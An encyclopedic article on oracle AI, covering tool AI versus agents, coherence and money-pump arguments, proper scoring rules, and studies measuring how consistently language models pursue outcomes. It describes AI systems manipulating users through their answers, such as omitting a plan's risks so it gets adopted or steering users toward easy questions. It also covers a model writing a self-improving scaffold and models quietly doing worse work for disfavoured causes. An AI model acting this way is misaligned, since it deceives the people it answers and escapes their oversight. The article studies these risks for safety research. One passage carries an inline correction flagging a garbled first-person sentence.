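# Oracle AI: question-answering systems without a consistent goal, and how their safety depends on use

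## What an oracle AI is

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't operate machinery, spend money or send messages on its own. It returns text or a number, and anything further happens because someone read the answer and acted on it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined it in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

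The idea of an oracle AI comes from research on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. A very capable system that acts on its own might competently pursue a badly chosen goal. If the system only answers questions, any action is left to people. Much then depends on what they ask, how carefully they read the answers, and what they do afterwards. This is especially true of an oracle with no consistent goal of its own, because the purposes it serves then come mostly from its users.

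A commenter on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, pointed out that the word has an older meaning in the theory of computation. In that field, an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one that no program could solve. The oracles in the safety literature are ordinary computer systems and can be wrong.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

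The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types, or "castes", which Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of aims that may be long-term. A tool, unlike a genie or a sovereign, does not direct itself towards goals.

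One participant in the group classed search engines and decision-support software as oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Grace noted that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, despite the grand name.

The types overlap. An oracle can be a tool, or it can be a goal-directed system that can act only by answering. Arbital classifies oracles as a type of genie, which makes sense if "answer this" is one command among many. A genie given only questions works as an oracle, and an oracle asked for step-by-step instructions gives its user much of what a genie would. In Bostrom's scheme, then, the types differ in the safety precautions they allow, not in what people could eventually achieve with them.

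The main precaution with an oracle is that a person can inspect its answer before anyone acts on it. A genie asked for a device builds it, whereas an oracle provides a blueprint that somebody can check first. This precaution depends on the quality of the inspection, and a blueprint that nobody on the staff understands can easily be approved. Bostrom also declined to rank the oracle as clearly the safest type, because it can give great power to whoever controls it. An oracle may also be physically sealed off from networks and equipment, which is called boxing, but this is an extra precaution and not part of what makes something an oracle.

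### Answering only, and not pursuing outcomes

The name "oracle" suggests that the system only answers questions and that its answers aren't part of a plan, but either can be true without the other.

An engineer can list a system's connections to check whether it only answers questions. It is much harder to see from outside whether the system pursues outcomes, because that depends on how it selects its outputs. Outcome optimisation here means choosing outputs because of the state of the world they will probably bring about.

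| | Does not optimise for outcomes | Optimises for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Only answers questions** | A route planner that displays the quickest way to the airport | A question-answerer that words its replies so that people will ask it easier questions |
| **Acts in the world** | A program that reads scientific papers and turns out popular books about them, with no target for sales or influence | A trading system that buys and sells in order to raise its owner's profit |

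The route planner is an example from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he observed that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, yet has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It does search for the shortest travel time, but only among routes on a map. Its search does not cover what might happen after the driver sees the screen, and the result is the same if the driver stays at home.

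If developers reward a question-answerer for its total accuracy over every question it will ever receive, an answer that nudges users towards easy questions raises that total. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists this among the known problems with oracles, warning that replies might steer users towards problems that are easy and useless. The system would do this entirely through its text answers, so inspecting its physical connections would not reveal the problem.

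The science-book program is an example from Grace, who called such systems "autonomous tools" and thought them plausible only for a limited range of tasks. A welding robot that repeats one fixed path is a clearer example of a system that acts without weighing results, since a sceptic might move the science-book program up a row because books are text.

Grace drew a similar map, but replaced the restriction to answers with oversight, meaning how much ongoing say humans have. The two are also worth distinguishing, because an operator who pastes every reply unread into a control system exercises almost no oversight, even though the AI has only answered questions.

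An earlier taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises, divides the top row of the table in about the same place. His "true oracular AIs" have goals and answer questions to serve them. His "oracular non-AIs" only compute outputs from inputs, and they include advisors (which answer "what ought we to do?"), question-answerers and predictors. Muehlhauser's labels define a system without goals as "not an AI", but this doesn't settle whether a system can answer questions very competently without having goals, which is still disputed.

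### What "consistently" adds

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants, can produce text designed to have a particular effect. If a user asks for a speech in favour of a new runway, the model will write one suited to winning over the audience. If a resident asks for a speech against the runway in the next conversation, it will write one just as good. The output in each conversation favours an outcome, but there is no outcome that both speeches serve.

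An oracle in this sense may favour some outcome in one conversation, and no outcome, or the opposite one, in the next. This inconsistency makes the combined effect of its conversations smaller. Suppose each of 10,000 conversations shifts the world by one unit. If they all push the same way, the total shift is 10,000 units. If a coin toss decides the direction of each, the net shift is typically around 100 units, the square root of the number of conversations. Inconsistency also makes long-term planning harder, because a deception that could succeed only next month would require the oracle to pursue the same goal in next month's conversations.

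But the coin-toss picture understates the risk. Real conversations are not independent, so a habit such as flattering the user could appear in all of them and push in one direction without any plan behind it. A single reply can also do great harm to the person who follows it, regardless of the other 9,999.

### Objectives, agents and the people involved

An *objective* is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text. An *outcome* is a state of the world that follows after the system gives an answer. A system can have a precise objective that refers to no outcome, as the route planner does.

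A *predictor* is a model that outputs probabilities for statements about the world. An *agent* chooses actions over time to bring about outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on three factors: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. The paper's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. In these terms, restricting a system to answers reduces its affordances, and keeping it from pursuing outcomes reduces its goal-directedness, but neither restriction makes it less intelligent. An oracle still has some affordances, because the paper counts the possibility of interacting with human operators as one.

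The *operator* is the person who asks the system questions, reads the answers and acts on them. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that decides who has access to the system, which tools it can use and which safeguards apply. With a commercial chat assistant, the operator is whoever is typing and the deployer is usually a company. In a small laboratory, one person may be both.

### Scoring a prediction

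Developers who want honest probabilities from a predictor need a score that rewards honesty. The standard example is squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that it will rain tomorrow. Her penalty is (r − x)², where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that she actually believes the probability to be p. Her expected penalty is then

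p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain r, so her report cannot change it. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If her belief is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 when she reports 70%, 0.25 when she exaggerates to 90% or hedges at 50%, and 0.30 when she claims certainty.

A score is a *proper scoring rule* if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between r and x, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. She would do best to report 100%, because her expected penalty would be 0.30, compared with 0.42 if she reported her true probability of 70%.

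The proof treats p as fixed while r varies, so it holds only if the report does not affect the event. A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets this condition, but a forecast of a bank run can change whether the run happens.

### A short history

LessWrong credits the name "oracle" to Bostrom. By August 2008, proposals for oracle AIs were common enough that Yudkowsky (2008) rebutted them in *Dreams of friendliness*, arguing that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

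The fullest early treatment is a 2012 paper by Armstrong and colleagues in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They examined various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that this limited form of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one, but "still remains potentially dangerous". A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, goes a little further, rating oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but warns that people could still fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the machine.

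According to the companion paper, libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to give it their own values. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. The oracle should also be far easier to specify, because human values take much longer to describe than the requirement to answer accurately.

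I think the paper's account is weaker for open-ended questions, because somebody who wants them answered "accurately" must still decide which of many true things belong in the reply.

*[Correction: the sentence above came out garbled and in the first person. It should read: "The argument weakens once the questions are open-ended, because somebody must still decide which of many true things belong in the reply."]*

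The groups' agreement also covers only the device. They would go on disagreeing about who should be allowed to use it, and for what.

Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" in the same year, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to his discussions with the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2011. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then presents the calculation to the user, along with the likely intermediate results and some alternatives, while an agent executes the action.

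Under this definition, a tool may search through outcomes very thoroughly, but it does not choose what to display for its effect on the reader. Its plans can still be lethal. If asked how to prevent human suffering, it might produce one plan to cure all diseases and another to kill everyone, since both would work. Preventing harm then depends on the user's judgement.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom classified oracles and tools alongside genies and sovereigns. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues revived the idea with a research programme for "Scientist AI", a deliberately non-agentic system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of acting. Much of the earlier work was about how to confine a machine that had goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues aim to leave the goals out, as Karnofsky did in his proposal for tool AI.

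### How far today's chat assistants fit

A chat assistant without tools comes close to an oracle in its outputs, because it returns text and the user decides what to do with it. "Answer" here has a broad sense that includes poems and computer code, though code acts as soon as somebody runs it. Once the deployer connects the same model to a browser, a mailbox or a machine that executes its code, the system moves to the bottom row of the table, although the model itself has not changed. Companies have strong reasons to make this connection. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading developers as focused on agents that would plan and act across almost all human tasks.

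Chat assistants fit the description of an oracle less closely when it comes to outcomes. Bengio and colleagues say that general-purpose systems are trained mainly to predict how a truncated text continues and to give answers that human labellers will like. An answer can't change how an existing text continues, but it does bring about a labeller's approval, which is an outcome, if a small one. Their design therefore doesn't make chat assistants oracles, and how near they come to the top left of the table has to be measured.

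An oracle AI affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers. Training determines what sort of answers the model gives. Suppose a duty engineer at a river authority then asks how likely the levee is to overflow on Thursday, and the system answers 70%. She may trust that figure more or less than it deserves. She opens the sluices upstream, and on Thursday the river stays below the top of the levee. The answer has helped to change the conditions in which the next question is asked.

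## Whether competence requires pursuing outcomes

A route planner finds good routes without having any goal about where people go. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a machine that answers hard questions on any subject could also lack goals about what people do. If that much competence always comes with goals, a strong oracle is a strong agent that can act only through its answers. If it doesn't, developers might be able to build a question-answering system that is far more capable than its users but has no goals about what they do next.

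### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that an AI can answer questions competently without pursuing outcomes, and that people should expect advanced AI to work this way by default. His "tool AI" calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent would carry it out. Programmers can therefore build a tool whenever the calculation is a separate step from acting on the result. Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but the same program could list its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always has this structure, since a system must consider and score several actions before it carries one out. Neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to bring something about, so he saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive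 people.

Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people said that advanced AI would come from programs that rewrite their own code, and that these would inevitably become agents. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that scoring options well requires gathering data, which is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, and if more would help, it prints a suggestion that people collect some. Others expected somebody to build an agent anyway in a race for power. He thought the remedy was security against reckless builders.

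Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He argued that a program can't calculate which action is best without predicting what each would cause, so a system that finds good plans is already searching over consequences. The instruction to summarise the result for the user looks harmless but requires another search. A plan to reform a country's hospitals doesn't fit on a screen the way a route does, so the program must select a few of its many predictions and put them into words. To do this well, it must predict what the reader will understand.

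If the program scores its explanations by how accurately the reader ends up understanding the subject, it will choose ones that inform. Scoring them by whether the reader gets a good result may lead it to choose a false explanation because that explanation produces the result.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the comparison with Google Maps. He noted that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily show why it predicted a particular rating. Karnofsky conceded that a way to display such reasons might be hard to design, but pointed out that ordinary software developers had repeatedly managed it.

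Yudkowsky's reply shows that a good planner must represent consequences, but not that it must choose its own output for the effects that output will have. The case for expecting any sufficiently capable system to choose its output this way rests on a more general argument about waste.

### The coherence argument

A capable system should not throw away things that it values. In this literature, a strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy does better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent *maximises expected utility* if it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that connects these ideas before attacking it:

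1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

People who make the argument usually add that such agents will look goal-directed, acquire resources and power, and resist being shut down.

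The usual illustration is a *money pump*, a series of trades that takes money from an agent with inconsistent preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, so he pays the dean $20 to switch. Suppose the dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500, and the professor prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by only $500. He will then pay $20 to move from assistant to associate, and another $20 to move from associate to full professor. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the same trades could be repeated. He preferred the new contract in every trade, yet he would have done better to refuse them all. No set of scores could match his preferences, because the full professorship would have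 to score higher than itself.

Consistent choices can also imply quantities, not only a ranking. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose Robert spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and cost $900,000 less. If no such change could improve his spending, we can describe it with a single price per life, apart from complications with purchases too large for his budget. Yudkowsky adds that this price need not exist in Robert's head, since the theorem describes only his outward behaviour, and Robert might think it taboo to put a price on life at all.

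### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah bases an objection on this gap between outward behaviour and what produces it in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any system, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the history the system produces and 0 to every other, so that the system counts as a perfect maximiser. A route planner maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it displays the quickest route whenever a driver asks, but this does not show that the planner is steering the world towards an outcome. Karnofsky had already observed in passing that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, although no such function drives the program.

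The professor's losses similarly depend on the assumption that he cares about the job and the money and not about the trading. If he enjoys visiting the dean and considers $20 a fair price for each visit, he has lost nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the objection that coherence arguments rule out no behaviour, so they are compatible with behaviour that isn't goal-directed and can't show that a coherent system has goals.

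Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still imply a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, even if they prove nothing about any particular system. If a system that already pursues something spends effort both on reaching a result and on undoing it, it has a reason to remove the conflict, and each repair makes it more single-minded. A system with no preferences about the world has no such conflicts to repair, so this kind of pressure only affects systems that already have some goal.

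Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. The utility function that assigns 1 to a system's actual history may be as long as the history itself, and it predicts nothing new. "Win at chess" is three words long and predicts good moves in positions nobody has seen before. When a short description of a goal predicts so much of what a system does, we can reasonably say the system pursues that goal. But coherence alone doesn't show whether such a description exists, so we have to study the particular system.

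Defenders of the coherence argument also point to training. If a developer rewards a system for later results, such as profit at the end of the year, a system that keeps returning to where it started earns less reward, so training favours systems that achieve those results. This supplies the missing premise that outcomes matter to the system, but only for systems trained this way.

### Preferences with gaps

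Thornley's objection is that the theorems don't say what the argument needs them to say. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
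- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of something else does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

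This makes completeness crucial, and it is easy to imagine preferences that lack it. Suppose a collector cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose with the extra dollar, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A trader might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. He offers her the egg plus a dollar, or the chance to go on and choose between the egg alone and the album. She may decline the egg and dollar, since she doesn't prefer them to the album, and then take the egg alone, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She then has a dollar less than she could have had. Thornley points out that she can avoid this by following a simple rule of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down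 the egg and dollar, she takes the album. The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows all the offers in advance and she can predict her own later choices. The trader can't exploit her, even though no utility function represents her preferences.

Some replies concern what counts as a coherence theorem. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not the primary one, and that critics who know only this theorem have misunderstood the debate. Yudkowsky himself makes a looser claim, that if an agent avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can attribute a matching kind of consistency to it. Thornley's objection doesn't refute this claim, but the claim doesn't imply that an agent will have every kind of consistency at once.

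A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* wanted a more compelling case against completeness, and against other possible routes to the same conclusion. Gustafsson offers a money pump for each of the four conditions. Thornley replies that the pumps for the other three assume completeness, and that Gustafsson is discussing what rationality requires, which may differ from what advanced machines will do.

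Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but this is less reassuring about oracles than it might sound. The collector still wants both the egg and the album, and she might go to great lengths to get either. An AI with gaps in its preferences could likewise pursue outcomes ruthlessly wherever it does have a preference. Although the coherence argument fails to prove that competent systems must maximise something in a worrying sense, they may still need aims.

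### Optimising an answer and optimising the world

The important question, then, is how a particular system selects its output. A program comparing business plans could score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, and report the highest-scoring plan. It could instead score each possible message by what would happen after the user read it, and send the highest-scoring message. Both methods search over consequences, as Yudkowsky said a planner must, but only the second optimises the world through its answers, so only the second could favour a misleading message because of its effect on the user.

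Suppose the owner of a bakery asks how to increase her profits. The program has found two plans and can predict how she will respond to each:

| What she reads | Gain if she carries it out | Chance that she does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, including its risks | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Plan Y, including its risks | $60,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Plan X, with its risks left out | $100,000 | 80% | $80,000 |

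A program that optimises its answer reports Plan X along with its risks, because that plan is worth the most if she follows it. But a program that optimises outcomes in the world leaves out the risks. If its designers prevent it from omitting anything, it recommends Plan Y, which is worse but which she is more likely to accept. It might do this even if its only goal were to increase her profits.

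Route-finding software optimises answers rather than outcomes, because it doesn't need to model whether the driver trusts the display. If she dislikes the route, she changes a setting and gets another.

The business plan is harder because its success depends on the owner. A plan she will abandon by March is a bad one, so even an honest estimate of its value has to account for her patience, her skills and how she reacts to setbacks. A program would need the same knowledge to manipulate her.

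Designers could remove the program's incentive to trick its owner by telling it to score each plan for an imaginary owner who follows the plan exactly, since tricking someone who already complies gains nothing. But the resulting plans may suit only someone that obedient, and they may be obviously terrible. If asked how to make the owner as happy as possible, the program might recommend drugs, though the real owner could read the recommendation and refuse.

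Alternatively, the program could predict how the real owner would behave and tell her, for example, that she has a 60% chance of giving up on this plan by spring. This informs her of her likely reaction instead of exploiting it. The program must still select which of thousands of possible plans to show her. If the developer adjusts that selection according to how customers' businesses perform afterwards, the program begins to optimise the world, even though it only displays text.

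### Dangerous plans from a planner that wants nothing

A program that only optimises its answers can still produce a catastrophic one. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a plan to prevent suffering by killing everyone, which is easy to recognise as catastrophic. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story about an answer that is harder to judge.

The system in the story is a text predictor with no wants and no memory between questions. Each step of its computation is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. He asks for a better way, and it gives him a short program to run. The program prompts the system for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

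The model needs no hidden motive to give this answer, because it is good at producing effective answers, and calling a capable model repeatedly is an effective way to get things done. Software that does this is called a scaffold, and here the model has written its own. The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed or bought many paperclips. But some of the generated programs might also have begun to coordinate the others and rewrite the parent program, until the whole collection became a self-improving system in pursuit of paperclips, even though the model itself had not changed.

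"Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" argues that the danger comes from how effective a model's answers are, and that agents are only the most accessible way for that effectiveness to do harm. Its author, Veedrac, imagines a user adding restrictions. If he forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. If he asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps him invent self-replicating machines, which could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. If he limits it to existing technology, its advice improves computers so much that someone else builds a dangerous AI.

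The story makes a good case that a question specifying only the goal leaves the choice of means to the search, and that powerful means are often dangerous, but a weaker one that the answers would lead to catastrophe. Each stage in the growth of the scripts might happen, but Veedrac doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. A commenter on Veedrac's post complained that it begins with an intuition, builds elaborate explanations around it and then presents them as an argument. The commenter also thought it clearly false, on any reasonable definitions, that a system's agency is independent of its power to optimise.

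Veedrac also acknowledges that aims would make a difference. The user can easily refuse to run the code, but we shouldn't expect refusing to be as easy if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run. *Agents are dangerous*, a page on the theory of agents, adds that agents can give themselves more optimisation power. A planner without aims can still produce a lethal plan, but it won't try to get the plan accepted.

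### Agency as three matters of degree

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the question more precise by developing the three-part account of agency from Bengio's 2025 paper. The paper comes from LawZero, a research organisation whose Scientist AI project also involves Bengio. The three parts are affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances range from those of a weighing scale, which can only display a number, to those of a language model with internet access, which can send emails and execute code. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect that removing any one would substantially reduce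 the risk. Veedrac's text predictor scores high only on intelligence, but the script would have supplied the affordances and goal-directedness.

The disagreement over oracles is then about whether goal-directedness can stay low as intelligence rises. Fornasiere and colleagues' basic example is the laws of physics, which predict what will happen without favouring any result. An apple falls the same way whether the person asleep beneath it is good or bad. This shows that perfect prediction does not logically require preferences.

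An exact simulation of every particle would never need to select what to compute, so it is less informative about machines that people could build. A practical predictor has limited time and must select which considerations to follow up. These choices may serve only the accuracy of the current answer, much as a route planner examines some roads and ignores others. But they also make it possible for an inner optimiser to arise, which is a goal-directed process inside the model that nobody specified.

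Another of the paper's examples is a classifier, which assigns labels to things. If it is trained on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, which is a proper scoring rule, it has no goal. If its developers put double weight on one label, the paper counts this as a preference. When that label is "tumour" and the true probability is p, the classifier minimises its expected penalty by reporting 2p/(1 + p), so it reports 46% for a scan with a 30% chance of showing a tumour. The classifier is biased, but it would make the same report whatever the doctor did next, and anyone who knows the formula can correct the bias. A chess engine's preference for winning is different because the engine adapts every move to the opponent's replies. Low goal-directedness can therefore mean a fixed bias, which is much easier to manage than a weak tendency to steer outcomes.

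According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model that only matches the distribution of some body of human text is not goal-directed in relation to that text. But people write to persuade, sell and coordinate, so a model that imitates them well will often produce text that serves a goal, even if the model itself has none. This imitation improves as the model gets better at prediction. Developers can also easily add goals through scaffolds or further training on instructions and human feedback.

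Low goal-directedness may also make a system less competent in some ways. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, a human scientist would want to run an experiment to decide between them, but LawZero's proposed system would average over them without seeking one. The system could still be excellent at working out what the evidence implies, but somebody else would have to look for new evidence.

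Route planners and ordinary classifiers show that a system can be competent in a narrow field without pursuing outcomes in the world. Some researchers argue that a system could answer questions about business plans as well as routes without pursuing outcomes, and a project to build one is still under way, according to Fornasiere and colleagues. Researchers can measure how consistently the language models already in use favour particular outcomes.

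## Measuring how consistently a model pursues outcomes

A language model with a stable aim, such as protecting the lives of animals, should favour the same outcomes when someone rewords the question or asks it again a week later. It should favour an outcome more strongly when that outcome protects more animals. Its other work should also change when an outcome depends on that work, because a ranking that affects only survey answers is closer to an opinion than to an aim. Researchers have tested language models for each of these signs, with conflicting results.

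### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and a model had to reply with only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked only about those likely to be most informative. They presented each of these pairs repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

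They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick x 84% of the time. The calculation produces a mean and a variance for every outcome. The researchers also checked how often these numbers predicted choices that they had left out of the fitting. If the predictions are good, a single ranking with some noise accounts for what the language model picks.

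The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, where a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

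These figures average over both orders of the options. A model that always replied "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes, even though it would give a definite answer if asked once. Wording also matters. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a test that presents a treatment for a deadly disease first by the 100 people it saves and then by the 200 who die. A model with a stable aim about lives should make the same choice both times.

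Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether order and wording could explain all the inconsistency. They asked seven models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Under their rule, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. One model, gpt-oss-20b, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

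The rule assumes that every option is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.1, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Under their formula, x is chosen over y 84% of the time and y over z 51% of the time, but x over z only 64% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the ranking never changes, so a violation alone doesn't refute their model. Their model would be contradicted by a cycle in which x is chosen over y, y over z, and z over x, each more than half the time.

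Chawla and colleagues suspect that a language model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but describing its choices between jokes took about three. If this explanation is right, the answer to an operator's value-laden question depends on which ranking happens to come up. But describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations took nearly five rankings, even though cities have only one correct order by population. Multiple rankings can therefore also come from patchy knowledge.

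### Making an outcome better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?*, much as Shah did, that a utility function fitted to one set of choices may not predict new ones. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form a seven-step "value ladder". They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never pick an outcome less often as it gets better.

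Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%. With reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem in text before it answers, these rates rose to 74.3% and 58.6%.

The test is strict because one small dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, about 60% of sequences would pass. The models' choices also closely fitted smooth curves that only rise or only fall. But the test is lenient towards a model that ignores the improvements altogether, because its flat line never falls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning switched on, at 80.1%. Part of that score may come from ignoring the differences between steps, because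 its average curve was notably flat and only 58% of its sequences had a detectable rising or falling trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

A similar problem appears when models judge prices on someone's behalf. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $260, it should also estimate that the traveller would need $40 in compensation for taking the worse one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared both kinds of answer for flights, apartments and hotels, and found persistent disagreement between the two across six models. An assistant that recommends purchases could therefore give different advice depending on which question it uses to estimate the traveller's preferences.

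### Whether the preferences affect the work

In all these tests, models state or imply a preference, which does not by itself show that they optimise for outcomes. A researcher can test for that by keeping the task the same and changing its consequences.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, which correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other models then compared work done for a top-third outcome with work done for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which.

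Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The panel could recognise better work, since work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8%. A model can therefore rank outcomes very predictably without any detectable effect on how well it writes.

In one awkward result, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons when winning would fund an obviously harmful cause. The competing work came from prompts that named no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so this may be a learned reaction to certain words, but it may also be a weak form of outcome optimisation. Either way, the quality of an answer can depend on what the user says it is for, and the user may not notice when it is worse.

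### Scoring goal-directedness

Another approach measures how much a proposed goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a utility function and a record of the system's actions. For each achievable level of utility, they find the most random policy that reaches it. The system's score depends on how accurately the best-fitting of these policies predicts its actions.

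Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two doors, and only one has a prize behind it. For a success rate of 90%, the most random policy simply picks the prize door 90% of the time. If the system does the same, this policy predicts its choices better than a coin toss by

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per choice.

A system that picks at random scores 0, and one that always finds the prize scores 1.

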